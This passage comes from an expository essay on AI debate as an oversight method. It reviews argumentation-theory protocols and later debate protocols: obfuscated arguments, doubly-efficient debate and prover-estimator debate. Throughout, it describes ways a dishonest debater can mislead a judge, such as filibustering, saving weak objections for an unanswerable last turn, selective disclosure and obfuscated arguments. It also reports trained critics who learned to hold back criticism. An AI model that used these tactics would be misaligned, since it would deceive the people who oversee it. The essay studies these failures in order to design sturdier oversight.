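3. White disagrees but has already asserted the opposite, so White asks why.
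4. Black has no further reason and offers the claim as its own support.
5. White still disagrees, but has already asserted the opposite and already asked why. White has no legal move, and the dialogue ends.

White's and Black's combined beliefs support the conclusion that the train will be late, because White's are stronger. But Black never asked White for a reason, so White never had a chance to mention the snow.

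Prakken's own framework has a narrower ban, which stops a player from giving the same reply to the same move twice. In AI debate, a ban on repeating wording would do little, because a model can rephrase. A ban on repeating a point would need someone to decide when two sentences make the same point. It could also hurt an honest debater whose opponent has ignored a question, since asking again may be the debater's best move.

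### Prakken's relevance rule

Players can also waste time on disputes that no longer affect the result. Prakken's 2005 framework prevents this by working out who is winning after every move. Each move except the first must reply to one earlier move by the other player, and must either attack that move or surrender to it:

| Earlier move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| claim φ | why φ | concede φ |
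| why φ | an argument for φ | retract φ |
| an argument | ask why a premise is true, or give a counterargument that defeats the argument | concede a premise or the conclusion |

The replies form a tree with the opening claim at its root. The opening claim and every attacking move are each either "in" or "out". A move is in if the other player has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out, so a move that nobody has attacked is in. Otherwise it is out. A player who concedes one premise of an argument has not surrendered to the argument, because the other premises remain open to challenge.

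One can work out each move's status by starting at the leaves of the tree and going back to the root. Prakken proves that every finite dialogue has exactly one solution. The current winner is the proponent if the opening claim is in and the opponent if it is out.

An attack is relevant if it changes the status of the opening claim. A surrender is relevant if an attack in its place would have been relevant. The turn passes as soon as the speaker becomes the current winner, so a turn contains any number of surrenders followed by at most one attack.

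In the following example, Petra (P) says that a parcel will arrive by Friday and Omar (O) doubts it. After seven moves, Omar could attack P5 by saying that the strike has not ended, or attack P7 by saying that the seller is abroad until Saturday. The last three columns give the status of each move before he replies and after each of these replies.

| Move | Attacks | After P7 | If O8 attacks P5 | If O8 attacks P7 |
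|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: The parcel will arrive by Friday | – | in | in | out |
| O2: Why? | P1 | out | out | in |
| P3: The courier promised it by Friday | O2 | out | out | out |
| O4: The courier broke its promises last month | P3 | out | in | out |
| P5: That was due to a strike, which has ended | O4 | in | out | in |
| O6: The promise covers only orders placed before noon, and this one was later | P3 | in | in | in |
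| P7: The seller is bringing the parcel in person on Thursday | O2 | in | in | out |

Petra is winning after P7. Her argument about the courier is out because she has not answered O6, but her argument about the seller is in, and one good answer to "Why?" is enough.

If Omar attacks P5, he revives his complaint about the courier's record. That complaint counts against P3, which is already out, so Petra is still winning and the rule forbids the reply. If he attacks P7, Petra has no standing answer to "Why?" and Omar becomes the current winner, so the rule allows it.

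A forbidden reply can become legal later. Suppose Omar attacks P7 and Petra then answers O6 by showing that she ordered at eleven in the morning. Her argument about the courier is in again, so she is winning. Omar may now reply that the strike has not ended, because that reply would put him back in the lead.

Petra could also leave O6 unanswered and try another reason. The rule keeps the dispute focused without forcing players to answer every point at once or stick with their first argument.

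### What the rule leaves out

The relevance rule depends only on the structure of the replies, so it could allow an argument like Prakken's example, "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round". In an AI debate, the judge would still have to decide whether a counterargument defeats its target, and a judge who accepts bad counterarguments will get the current winner wrong.

The rule can also block honest concessions. After P7, Omar cannot concede that the strike has ended, because an attack on P5 would be irrelevant. AI debate protocols should probably apply the rule only to attacks, since a concession takes few words and lets the judge see what the debaters no longer dispute.

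Speeches in AI debate usually make several points, but the rule allows only one attack per turn. Prakken offers a weaker version for settings such as parliamentary debate, where speakers reply to a whole speech at once. An attack is weakly relevant if it gives the speaker a new way to win or removes one of the opponent's. Under this version, Omar could attack both of Petra's arguments in one turn. He still could not dispute the strike after P7, because none of Petra's ways to win depends on it.

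Under the weaker rule, a player must answer all the opponent's successful lines of attack to regain the lead. With word limits, this would reward a debater for making more attacks than its opponent has room to answer.

### How much the order of arguments matters

Parsons, McBurney and colleagues (2007), in *On the relevance of utterances in formal inter-agent dialogues*, compare three tests of relevance for dialogues that consist only of arguments. A new argument might have to:

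- change the status of the first argument, much as in Prakken's rule;
- connect to the first argument through a chain of attacks; or
- connect to the most recent argument.

In the parcel dispute, the test that a move must connect to the first move would allow Omar's attack on P5, even though the attack changes nothing. The test that a move must connect to the latest move would rule out O6, which goes back to P3, and P7, which goes back to O2.

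Parsons and colleagues then ask when a dialogue ends with no player having another argument against anything already put forward. This always happens if the rules permit every argument connected to the first one. In that case, if the players' knowledge does not change during the dialogue, it determines the outcome regardless of the order in which they present their arguments.

If each argument must attack the latest one, the players are guaranteed to state all their arguments only when those arguments form a single chain in the right order. Otherwise, the protocol can end the dialogue while a player still has a good argument to make. Which argument a player uses first can then decide the result, leaving what Parsons and colleagues call room for rhetoric. The test based on the first argument's status guarantees a full discussion only under further conditions.

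*Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*, by Dunne and Bench-Capon, studies games in which players take turns countering the opponent's most recent argument. The 2018 debate game is similar in that a debater loses if it abandons its line of argument. This rule suits perfect players, who would choose the best line at the start, but a real debater may lose a case it could have won with a different opening.

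Prakken identifies another problem with never going back to earlier moves. Suppose the proponent argues A, the opponent replies B, and the proponent answers with C. The premises of A and C together may provide a new argument, D, against A. The opponent could not have used D before hearing C, and if the rules allow only one reply to each move, the opponent cannot use D afterwards because B was already the reply to A.

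### Filibustering

Under the relevance rule, a player can still avoid defeat by challenging one premise after another, which Prakken calls filibustering. A challenge to any premise that the winning side depends on is relevant, because an unanswered "why" makes its target "out".

A dialogue that has to end may still take a very long time. Suppose a claim rests on two premises, each of those rests on two more, and so on for ten levels, with the premises on the last level being facts in the context that nobody may dispute. The challenger can question the claim and every premise on the first nine levels, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 challenges. The proponent can answer all of them, and each challenge is relevant when the challenger makes it. A challenger who knew which premise was doubtful could follow a single line of premises to the bottom in ten challenges.

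People can often leave such matters to conventions, such as not challenging too much. Prakken warns that this may not work for self-interested software agents, which "will explore the entire space of possibilities to avoid losing". Debaters trained by self-play have the same incentive, so designers should not rely on conventions to restrain them.

Prakken mentions two remedies for filibustering. The first is to add a context, a set of facts that both players must accept, so that challenges stop when they reach one of those facts. In debates about a story, verified quotations can serve as the context. Choosing a context is harder when the debaters know much more than the judge, because the judge may not know which facts belong in it.

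The other remedy is to let a third party reverse the burden of proof after a challenge, so that the challenger has to argue against the premise. This can protect a premise that neither side can check, so the third party has to tell a reasonable doubt from a delaying tactic, which may be difficult for a weak judge.

A designer could instead give the challenger a fixed number of challenges. Ten would be enough to reach the bottom of the example above, but not to question everything. The limit would be harmless if the challenger knew where the weak premise was. Otherwise, the challenger would have to guess at each level and would probably miss it.

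A turn limit ends the dialogue whatever the players do. Walton and Krabbe's persuasion game stops after a fixed number of turns, and its outcome depends only on the players' commitments. In Prakken's example of the game, after two turns each, neither player has conceded the other's claims or retracted their own, so stopping there would leave no winner.

Giving victory to whoever is ahead when the dialogue stops would avoid a draw, but under the relevance rule, the winner would always be whoever completed the last turn. That rule passes the turn only when the speaker has taken the lead. Petra would win the parcel dispute if it stopped after seven moves, and Omar would win if it stopped after eight. A judge who considers the whole exchange can avoid this result, but only by doing more than tracking unanswered attacks.

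### Saving an argument for the last turn

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed limits the number of statements, and later experiments limit the number of rounds, so every debate ends. But debaters have a reason to save an argument for the final turn, because nobody can answer it.

The incentive to hold back an objection until nobody can answer it is strongest for bad arguments. Suppose, for illustration, that a false objection persuades the judge 70% of the time if it goes unanswered and 20% of the time after a reply, while a sound objection persuades the judge 80% of the time unanswered and 75% after a reply. Holding back the false objection then gains the debater 50 percentage points, compared with five for the sound one.

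Five points may still be enough for training to reinforce the habit. A 2026 forum post, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, describes an experiment in which critics learned to save their most valuable criticism for the final turn. Competitive debate deals with this by banning new arguments in the closing speeches.

### Paying for another round

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano proposed "recursion payments", which let the debaters decide when to stop. Their debates focused on one disputed claim at a time, and a random draw could decide which debater chose the next claim. A dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question whenever it won the draw, so that the debate never reached a claim simple enough for the judge. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose.

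After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to pay. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is willing, it pays and chooses what to examine next. If both are, a random draw selects one of them. Black and Hunter's inquiry similarly ends when both agents close it, but here a debater must pay to continue.

A researcher commenting on the forum post suggests using the same reward deductions to discourage last-turn arguments. If Bob says something badly wrong at the end, Alice can give up a little of her reward to explain the mistake. Bob then gains less from saving a bad argument for the end, because he cannot be sure his turn is the last.

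Suppose a debater scores 1 for winning and loses 0.05 for requesting another round. Bob's late objection cuts Alice's chance of winning from 80% to 40%. If the objection is false and her reply would restore her chance to 80%, she expects to gain 0.40 before the deduction, so she should request another round. If the objection is sound and a reply would raise her chance only to 42%, she expects to gain 0.02, which is less than the deduction, so she should let the debate end. The deduction therefore favours replies that are likely to change the judge's mind, including misleading ones.

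Payments also let Bob impose losses on Alice by raising false objections. If he raises six and she pays to answer each, she loses 0.30 even if she wins the debate. Giving her payments to Bob would keep the game zero-sum, but it would directly reward him for each objection she answers. Refunding Alice if she wins would protect her, but a dishonest debater that expects to win would also expect to lose less by continuing.

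A price does not guarantee that the debate will end either. A debater cannot recover money it has already spent, so at each stage it compares only the cost of the next round with what that round might gain. Two debaters could each keep paying in the hope of having the last word, and together spend more than the victory is worth. A fixed budget for payments would guarantee an end, but a debater whose money outlasted its opponent's could save an argument until the opponent could not afford to answer it.

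## Does the winner of a dialogue have the better case?

A debate can end on time and still have the wrong winner. Logicians test whether a dialogue game produces the right winner by comparing its result with a separate calculation of which arguments hold up against the arguments that attack them.

### Which arguments survive

An argumentation framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, is a set of arguments with a record of which attacks which. It ignores what the arguments say. The grounded extension is the set of arguments that a cautious reasoner would accept from the framework. For a finite framework, one can compute it as follows:

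1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument if step 2 has rejected all its attackers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Paul and Olga's dispute about the car contains four arguments:

| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A: The car is safe, since it has an airbag | – |
| B: It is unsafe, since newspapers report faulty airbags | A |
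| C: Newspapers are unreliable on technical matters | B |
| D: It is unsafe, since its maximum speed is very high | A |

Nothing attacks C or D, so both are accepted. C rules out B, and D rules out A. The grounded extension is therefore {C, D}, and Paul's claim fails. If Paul adds argument E, that a high maximum speed is no danger at ordinary speeds, then E rules out D. Both of A's attackers, B and D, are now ruled out, so the extension becomes {A, C, E}.

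When two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either of them, the procedure accepts neither. A judge who has to choose between them still needs a burden of proof.

A simple game gives the same results. The proponent states the argument in question, and the players then take turns attacking each other's latest argument. A player who has no reply loses, and the proponent does not win a game that goes on forever. Once Paul has E, he can answer B with C and D with E, so he wins whichever objection Olga chooses. If Paul lacks E, Olga wins by playing D.

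In a finite framework, the proponent has a winning strategy for an argument exactly when that argument is in the grounded extension. If it is in the extension, the procedure accepted a counterattack to each of its attackers at an earlier stage. The proponent always plays one of these counterattacks and eventually reaches an argument that nothing attacks. If the argument is not in the extension, at least one of its attackers faces no attack from inside the extension, since otherwise step 3 would have accepted the argument. The opponent plays that attacker. Any reply to it also lies outside the extension, so the opponent always has another move.

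This theorem is about the best possible play, and a single game may give a different result. In the version without E, Olga could mistakenly open with B. Paul would answer with C and win, because she cannot go back and try D. The same can happen in an AI debate, which is also a single game.

### What follows from the arguments stated

A win might reflect the arguments the players stated, everything they know between them, or the truth, and these can differ. Suppose Paul knows E but forgets to mention it, and the car has faulty brakes that neither player knows about. The stated arguments count against the car's safety, while the players' joint knowledge supports it. The car is unsafe, so a verdict against Paul would be correct, but only by luck.

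Prakken's system of replies marks each move "in" or "out", and he proves that wins in this system match the stated arguments. The proponent is winning exactly when the dialogue contains an argument for the topic that belongs to the grounded extension of all the arguments that can be built from the premises of defended arguments. An argument is defended if every "why" about its premises has been answered and the speaker has not retracted any part of it under challenge.

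The theorem has two conditions. Nobody may have conceded or retracted anything, because a player can surrender by mistake. The players must also have stated every counterargument that can be built from the premises already stated. Prakken calls this a strong condition. It fails, for example, when two of the proponent's arguments together supply the premises for an objection that the opponent never makes. Prakken had already found in *Relating protocols for dynamic dispute with logics for defeasible argumentation* (2001) that some protocols that work with fixed information are unsound when it can change.

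Two reasonable rules can also combine to make the wrong player win. Suppose players must keep their commitments consistent and may make only relevant moves. Prakken gives a counterexample in symbols, which a dispute about a meeting can illustrate:

1. Petra says that the meeting will go ahead, since they have a room and the chair is free.
2. Omar asks why she thinks they have a room. Petra says that the secretary confirmed it by email.
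3. Omar questions whether there was an email. Petra points to the booking calendar instead.
4. Omar argues that the chair is not free, since the secretary sent no email.

Petra has a good answer. The secretary doesn't write when the calendar already shows a booking, so the missing email is not evidence about the chair. But to give this answer, Petra must accept that there was no email, and she is still committed to the claim that there was one. She cannot retract that claim, because the calendar has already settled the question of the room, which makes a retraction irrelevant. She therefore loses even though she has a winning argument. This is another reason to exempt retractions from the relevance rule.

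Fan and Toni (2014), in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, design protocols which guarantee that if a dialogue succeeds, its claim is acceptable in a framework shared by the two agents. The agents build this framework by contributing rules, assumptions and the statements that would contradict those assumptions. The protocol limits which moves are legal, and a further check determines whether the dialogue has succeeded.

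Fan and Toni prove this for three definitions of "acceptable". The most permissive requires only an admissible set, a set of arguments that does not attack itself and counterattacks everything that attacks it. If two arguments attack only each other, each forms an admissible set on its own, so a claim and its rival could both succeed. Neither argument is acceptable under the other two definitions, grounded and ideal. The ideal definition requires an admissible set that lies within every maximal admissible set. A protocol meant to choose between rival answers should use one of these stricter definitions.

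The theorem holds even if the agents invent rules, because it covers only what follows from their statements. A debater could therefore win a sound dialogue with false premises that its opponent failed to challenge.

### What follows from everything the parties know

Results about joint knowledge need assumptions about how the parties behave. Prakken reports two results from 2003. Parsons and McBurney proved that, under one protocol, if both parties end up committed to the topic, their combined beliefs support it. Parsons and other coauthors proved that this does not always hold under a different protocol. The parties' combined beliefs can also support a claim that they never agree on, as happened with White's claim in the late-train example. Prakken notes that sometimes no legal dialogue would lead them to agree.

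Protocols of this kind require agents to consult their beliefs before they speak. A confident agent may assert anything for which it has an argument. A careful agent may do so only if it has no stronger counterargument, and a thoughtful agent needs an argument that is acceptable given all the information available to it. Similar rules cover what an agent may accept.

These rules can determine whose case the judge hears. Prakken replays the dispute about the car under one such protocol, assuming that both players believe from the start everything they say in the original. Only Olga gets to develop her arguments if she is confident, and only Paul gets to develop his if she is thoughtful. The players don't reach agreement in either version.

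A judge can't enforce such rules in an AI debate, because the transcript does not show what the debaters believe. The guarantee for Black and Hunter's inquiry dialogues also depends on agents disclosing what they know, but a debater trying to win has reason to disclose only what helps it.

### Choosing what to reveal

In *On the outcomes of formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) examine how much tactics affect the result of a dialogue. They argue that such effects violate the principles of mechanism design, the study of rules for self-interested players, and identify ways to prevent the effects.

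Disclosure is a hard tactic to prevent because new information can help either side. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) discusses a murder suspect who says that someone stole the ID card found near the scene. When the accuser says that only the suspect was nearby, the suspect replies that he was at facility A. But nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so his alibi contradicts his story about the theft. The accuser could raise this objection only after the suspect gave his alibi.

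In Governatori and colleagues' model, both players know certain facts, and each has private if-then rules. A player chooses which rules to reveal in each turn, and either player can then use them. If two rules support opposite conclusions and neither has priority, the players can't establish either conclusion.

Two of their symbolic examples fit a dispute about whether a shop is open. In one, the lights are on, a van is outside and it is Sunday. Petra can argue that the shop is open because the lights are on, or because the van means a delivery and a delivery means the shop is open. If she mentions only the lights, Omar has no answer, because he doesn't know that the van means a delivery. If she mentions the delivery, he learns this and can reply that deliveries keep the staff busy, and that the shop closes on Sundays when the staff are busy.

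In the other example, Petra needs to say more. A notice in the window suggests that the staff are stocktaking, and Omar knows that the shop closes for stocktaking on Sundays. If Petra mentions only the lights, Omar can block her argument. If she adds that the staff do not stocktake on Sundays, he can no longer establish that they are stocktaking, and her argument stands.

A player with 20 private rules has more than a million sets of rules to choose from. Governatori and colleagues prove that choosing a set that establishes the player's claim is NP-complete. The player can quickly check whether a given set works, because the logic is easy to compute. But finding a set that works is as hard as any problem in NP, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. The proof translates a problem already known to be NP-complete, about agents with beliefs, intentions and obligations, into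 a choice of what to reveal.

This is a worst-case result, and trained debaters might choose well in most debates. But the result gives an honest debater no advantage, since it may also fail to find the set of facts that would prove its case.

Rahwan and Larson, among others, have used Dung's framework to study strategic argument. Suppose the judge computes the grounded extension of the revealed arguments, and each player wants as many of their own arguments as possible to be in it. Players can hide arguments but not invent them. Then a player can safely reveal everything if no chain with an odd number of attacks leads from one of their arguments to another, or back to itself. An odd chain can harm the argument at its end, while an even chain can only defend it against its attackers.

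For example, suppose a defendant says he was at home, but a security camera shows him elsewhere. A witness says the camera's clock was wrong. If the defendant proves that the witness is unreliable, he removes the objection to the camera footage, which then defeats his alibi. Three attacks lead from his argument about the witness to his alibi, so he should keep quiet about the witness.

This condition assumes that revealing an argument does not give the opponent material for new ones. The murder suspect's alibi did give the opponent such material. Debaters who write in ordinary prose constantly supply each other with premises, so full disclosure will often be risky for them.

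### A debate with time for two arguments

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) ask which rules lead a listener to the right answer most often when time is short. In their model, five independent aspects of a question each favour Alice or Bob, and whoever has at least three should win. Both debaters know whom each aspect favours, but the listener does not. Debaters can only point to aspects in their own favour, and they cannot lie. The listener has time for two arguments and decides beforehand which combinations will be persuasive.

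The table shows how many of the 32 possible cases each rule gets wrong, counting a coin toss as half a mistake. The percentages assume that all cases are equally likely.

| Procedure | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone speaks and wins with any two aspects | 10 | 31% |
| Alice alone speaks and needs two from {1, 2, 3} or both of {4, 5} | 4 | 12.5% |
| Both speak at once, with the best rule | 5 | 16% |
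| Alice speaks and Bob replies, with the best rule | 3 | 9% |

Because the aspects are divided into two groups, anyone with three aspects must have at least two in the same group, so Alice always wins when she should. She wins wrongly only when she has one of the four qualifying pairs and no other aspect.

The best rule for an argument and a reply is less obvious:

| Alice argues | Bob wins if he replies with |
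|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

All five aspects carry the same weight, but the listener can also infer from Bob's choice of reply what he could not say. Suppose Alice argues aspect 1 and Bob replies with 3. He would have won with 2, so the listener can infer that 2 favours Alice. She then needs only one of the two remaining aspects, which gives her a 75% chance of being right. If Alice had an argument Bob couldn't answer, she would have used it. So if Bob replies with 2, the listener can infer that she had none, and her chance of being right falls to 20%.

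Alice would also have won if she had argued 3 and Bob had replied with 1, so whoever speaks first wins when the two debaters argue these aspects. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains at least one pair like this.

Glazer and Rubinstein also found signs that people judge replies in a similar way. They asked students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, after an opponent had shown that it had declined in Bangkok. The students could cite an improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners take any other reply as an admission that the nearby city supports the opponent.

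If a debater in an AI debate avoids the obvious reply, the judge could likewise count that against it. The inference is weaker there, because the debater may not have known the reply or had room for it.

The listener's rule must also be easy to state. If Bob has to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East, the listener makes seven mistakes. If Alice speaks alone and both her cities must come from the same group, the listener makes only four. So adding an opponent can make the listener less accurate if the rule for judging replies is too crude.

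The listener makes no mistakes if Alice can make a richer kind of claim. She names three aspects that she says favour her, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them favours him. If Alice deserves to win, she can name three that he cannot refute. Otherwise, at least one of her three claims is false, and Bob has to disprove only one to win.

### True evidence that misleads

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* models an AI debate with an unlimited number of facts, which it calls features. The correct answer is a number from 0 to 1, such as a probability. Each debater gives an answer, then the two take turns revealing N features each. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly on every feature revealed. A debater's score depends on how much closer its answer is than its opponent's to the judge's final estimate. Debaters cannot gain by lying about a feature,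 because the judge could check it and penalise them.

If each debater can reveal N features, the debate favours the truth when the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal them all without help. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the judge's error can reach its maximum, and for some questions it averages 1/2.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are sound, and each bolt has a 50% chance of being sound. All ten are in fact sound. In a five-round debate, the honest debater shows the judge five sound bolts, while the opponent makes true but irrelevant statements about the paint. The judge's estimate of the probability that the bridge is safe rises to only 1/32, or about 3%.

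The paper describes two other kinds of difficult question. In the first, the judge learns almost nothing until they see the last fact. For example, if the question is whether an odd number of the ten bolts are faulty, and each bolt has a 50% chance of being faulty, the judge's estimate stays at 50% until they have seen all ten. In the second, which arises if faults are rare, the judge is confident throughout but changes their mind each time a debater reveals another fault.

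In the other kind, a dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. It might reveal a crack in a beam, and the honest debater must then use a turn to show that engineers have repaired it. Some problems take several turns to explain away, and the judge may lose patience before the explanation is finished.

Debate works better when a few facts matter much more than the rest. In one version, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. If L is the most the answer can vary, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. This bound is L/16 after 16 rounds and L/1,024 after 100.

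When the pieces of evidence are independent, the debate has a single best answer, and each debater should present its strongest evidence first. The judge can still be badly wrong if one side has a few strong points and the other has many weak ones. Suppose the question is whether a supplier is reliable, and the judge starts at even odds. Two facts are each ten times as likely if the supplier is reliable, and ten other facts are each twice as likely if it is not. Together they give odds of 100 to 1,024, or about a 9% chance that the supplier is reliable. But after two rounds, the judge has seen both strong facts and only two weak ones, which gives odds of 100 to 4, or a 96% chance. If the debater with the strong facts fills its later turns with irrelevant ones, the judge does not conclude that the supplier is probably unreliable until round seven.

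The paper suggests checking whether the result changes when the debaters swap speaking order. If optimal debaters leave the judge at 40% in one order and 70% in the other, every answer between those figures is equally good for them, and the least accurate of those answers is off by at least 15 percentage points. But a debate can fail even when order makes no difference, as in the bridge example, where the judge ends up at about 3% whoever speaks first.

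The judge reaches the wrong verdict about the bridge by considering only what the debaters reveal. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener would also consider what the opponent left out. One faulty bolt would have proved the bridge unsafe, and the opponent never showed one. If the judge declares the bridge safe unless the opponent reveals a faulty bolt, a single turn is enough for a correct verdict. This rule works only if the opponent knows the condition of every bolt.

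Inspecting a single bolt cannot settle whether the number of faults is odd. But the debaters could make claims about whole groups of bolts and halve the disputed group each round, as in the prime-counting debate. About ten rounds would be enough for 1,000 bolts. For this to work, the debaters would have to make claims that might be false, and the rules would have to hold them to those claims.

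## Arguments too long to check, and the protocols that address them

A judge can settle a question about 1,000 bolts by inspecting just one if each round of debate halves the disputed group. The best-known theorem about AI debate extends this method to any computation that uses limited memory, but it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Later protocols are designed to keep the theorem's guarantee when the debaters' computing power is limited.

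### Why debate reaches PSPACE

The theorem by Irving and colleagues covers every problem in PSPACE, a class that limits how much memory a computation may use but not how long it may run. A program with 50 bits of memory can be in 2⁵⁰ states, so it can run for about a quadrillion steps before it stops or repeats itself.

Suppose Alice says that such a program ends with the answer "yes" and states what its memory contains halfway through. If her answer is false, there is a mistake in the first half of the run or in the second. Bob picks a half, Alice states the contents of memory in the middle of that half, and they continue. After about 50 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

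Without cross-examination of earlier copies of the debaters, debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. This is because a computer can determine who would win by going through every possible debate one at a time, keeping only the current one in memory.

This debate is easy for the judge but hard for the debaters. Alice has to know the state of the memory after half a quadrillion steps, and Bob has to know which half contains the mistake. They can know this because the theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power.

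### How little the judge has to read

If debaters are that powerful, the judge needs to read very little of what they write. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a question as the smallest number of bits a judge can read and still decide it correctly.

Their main method represents a computation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ m bits for a circuit of m gates, and then the values of that gate and its two inputs, which take one bit each. In total, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, or 13 bits for a circuit of 1,024 gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination, although it doesn't involve questioning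 an earlier copy of a debater.

The judge's own reasoning can also be treated as a circuit. Alice writes out how the judge would evaluate the debate, and Bob points to a step in that evaluation, so the judge only has to read a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. This is enough for exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length that is the same for all questions of a given length.

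A judge cannot do much better than this. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Even a judge who chooses at random what to read, and who may be wrong a third of the time, must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that about 20 bits are enough for a million-bit question, but that is closer to the minimum. Their method needs about 43 bits if the judge's circuit has n² gates and 63 if it has n³, which is still very few.

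These figures count only what the judge reads. Alice still has to write a value for every gate, and the protocol assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The debaters must also know the judge's circuit, which nobody could write down for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters and opaque judges among their open problems.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

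A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose N is the product of two different large primes. Fast tests show that N is not prime, but there is no known fast method for finding its factors. Alice claims that N is prime because no number from 2 up to √N divides it. She splits this range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. Exactly one of these two claims is false, and Bob would have to factor N to know which.

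If N has 2,048 bits, it takes about 1,000 rounds of halving to reach a single number, and Bob has to pick the correct half in every round. If he picks the wrong half once, all of Alice's remaining claims are true.

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They doubt that the example about primes would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But they also give a general recipe. Suppose F is false and Alice wants to argue for it. She picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false. Her premises are "A" and "if A then F". One of them must be false, but nobody knows which. She then defends the first premise with another such statement, B, and the second with C. This gives her four claims:

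| Alice's claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If (if B, then A), then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is true |
| If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, Alice has 1,024 claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true, so Bob would honestly say that any one of them is almost certainly right. A judge who checked claims at random would have to check 973 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the false one.

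Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in debates between people. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. The honest arguments were long too. One had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side.

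The judge can therefore be misled whichever debater has the burden of production. If Bob can win just by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere, he can defeat any long argument, including a correct one. If he has to produce the flaw, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument.

Better debaters might not solve the problem. An expert often knows an answer from concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. The argument written for the layperson may have a completely different structure, in which case the expert's knowledge doesn't help much in finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw when the conclusion is false. This holds if the argument is short, or if it takes many flaws to make its conclusion false.

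### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to meet this condition is to accept only arguments that are short enough to write out in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a protocol for these. In its simplest version, the debate has three moves:

1. Alice carries out the task and writes down every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
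3. The judge reads that step and whatever it depends on, and decides whether it is correct. If the step is a matter of judgement, a person answers.

If a task takes T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, only slightly more than the task itself, and the number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. The protocol is called "doubly-efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. To judge a debate about a long legal contract, for example, a person might read only a few sentences.

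Obfuscation fails because Bob can go through the steps one by one. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so honesty is a dominant strategy. But Bob needs to predict what a person would say about each step, and the theory assumes he can do this accurately.

People also disagree, so the paper has a second version of the protocol for uncertain judgements. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would answer "yes". The debaters then jointly generate a random number, which neither can control, to decide which answer the record continues with. Bob can stop at any step where he disputes Alice's probability, and the judge then asks a sample of people. In the paper's example, an AI reviews studies on caffeine and learning. Alice says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a serious flaw in one of the studies. When Bob objects, she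 wins if the share of people who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

This version works only if small errors don't have large effects. If each probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final result must change by at most Kδ, for some fixed K. Averaging many people's answers meets this condition easily, but checking whether an odd number of them answered "yes" does not, because a single error reverses the result.

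The number of human judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the task, but it can be large. Even for K = 1, the published protocol has the judge detect an error of 1/600 in a probability, which takes about 20 million answers on the disputed step. A practical version would presumably use a much coarser check.

The main limitation is that Alice has to write out her whole argument. If she has written a large program, for example, she must document why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The 2018 game avoided this by letting debaters examine one small part of a huge argument.

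### Prover-estimator debate

The other kind of argument people can trust takes many errors to overturn. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) built a protocol for such arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, without having to find a flaw in any of them. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

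1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". Alice receives a small payment, which is larger on average if Bob thinks her answer likely.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the probability of each combination. Together these imply a new probability for the claim. If it differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
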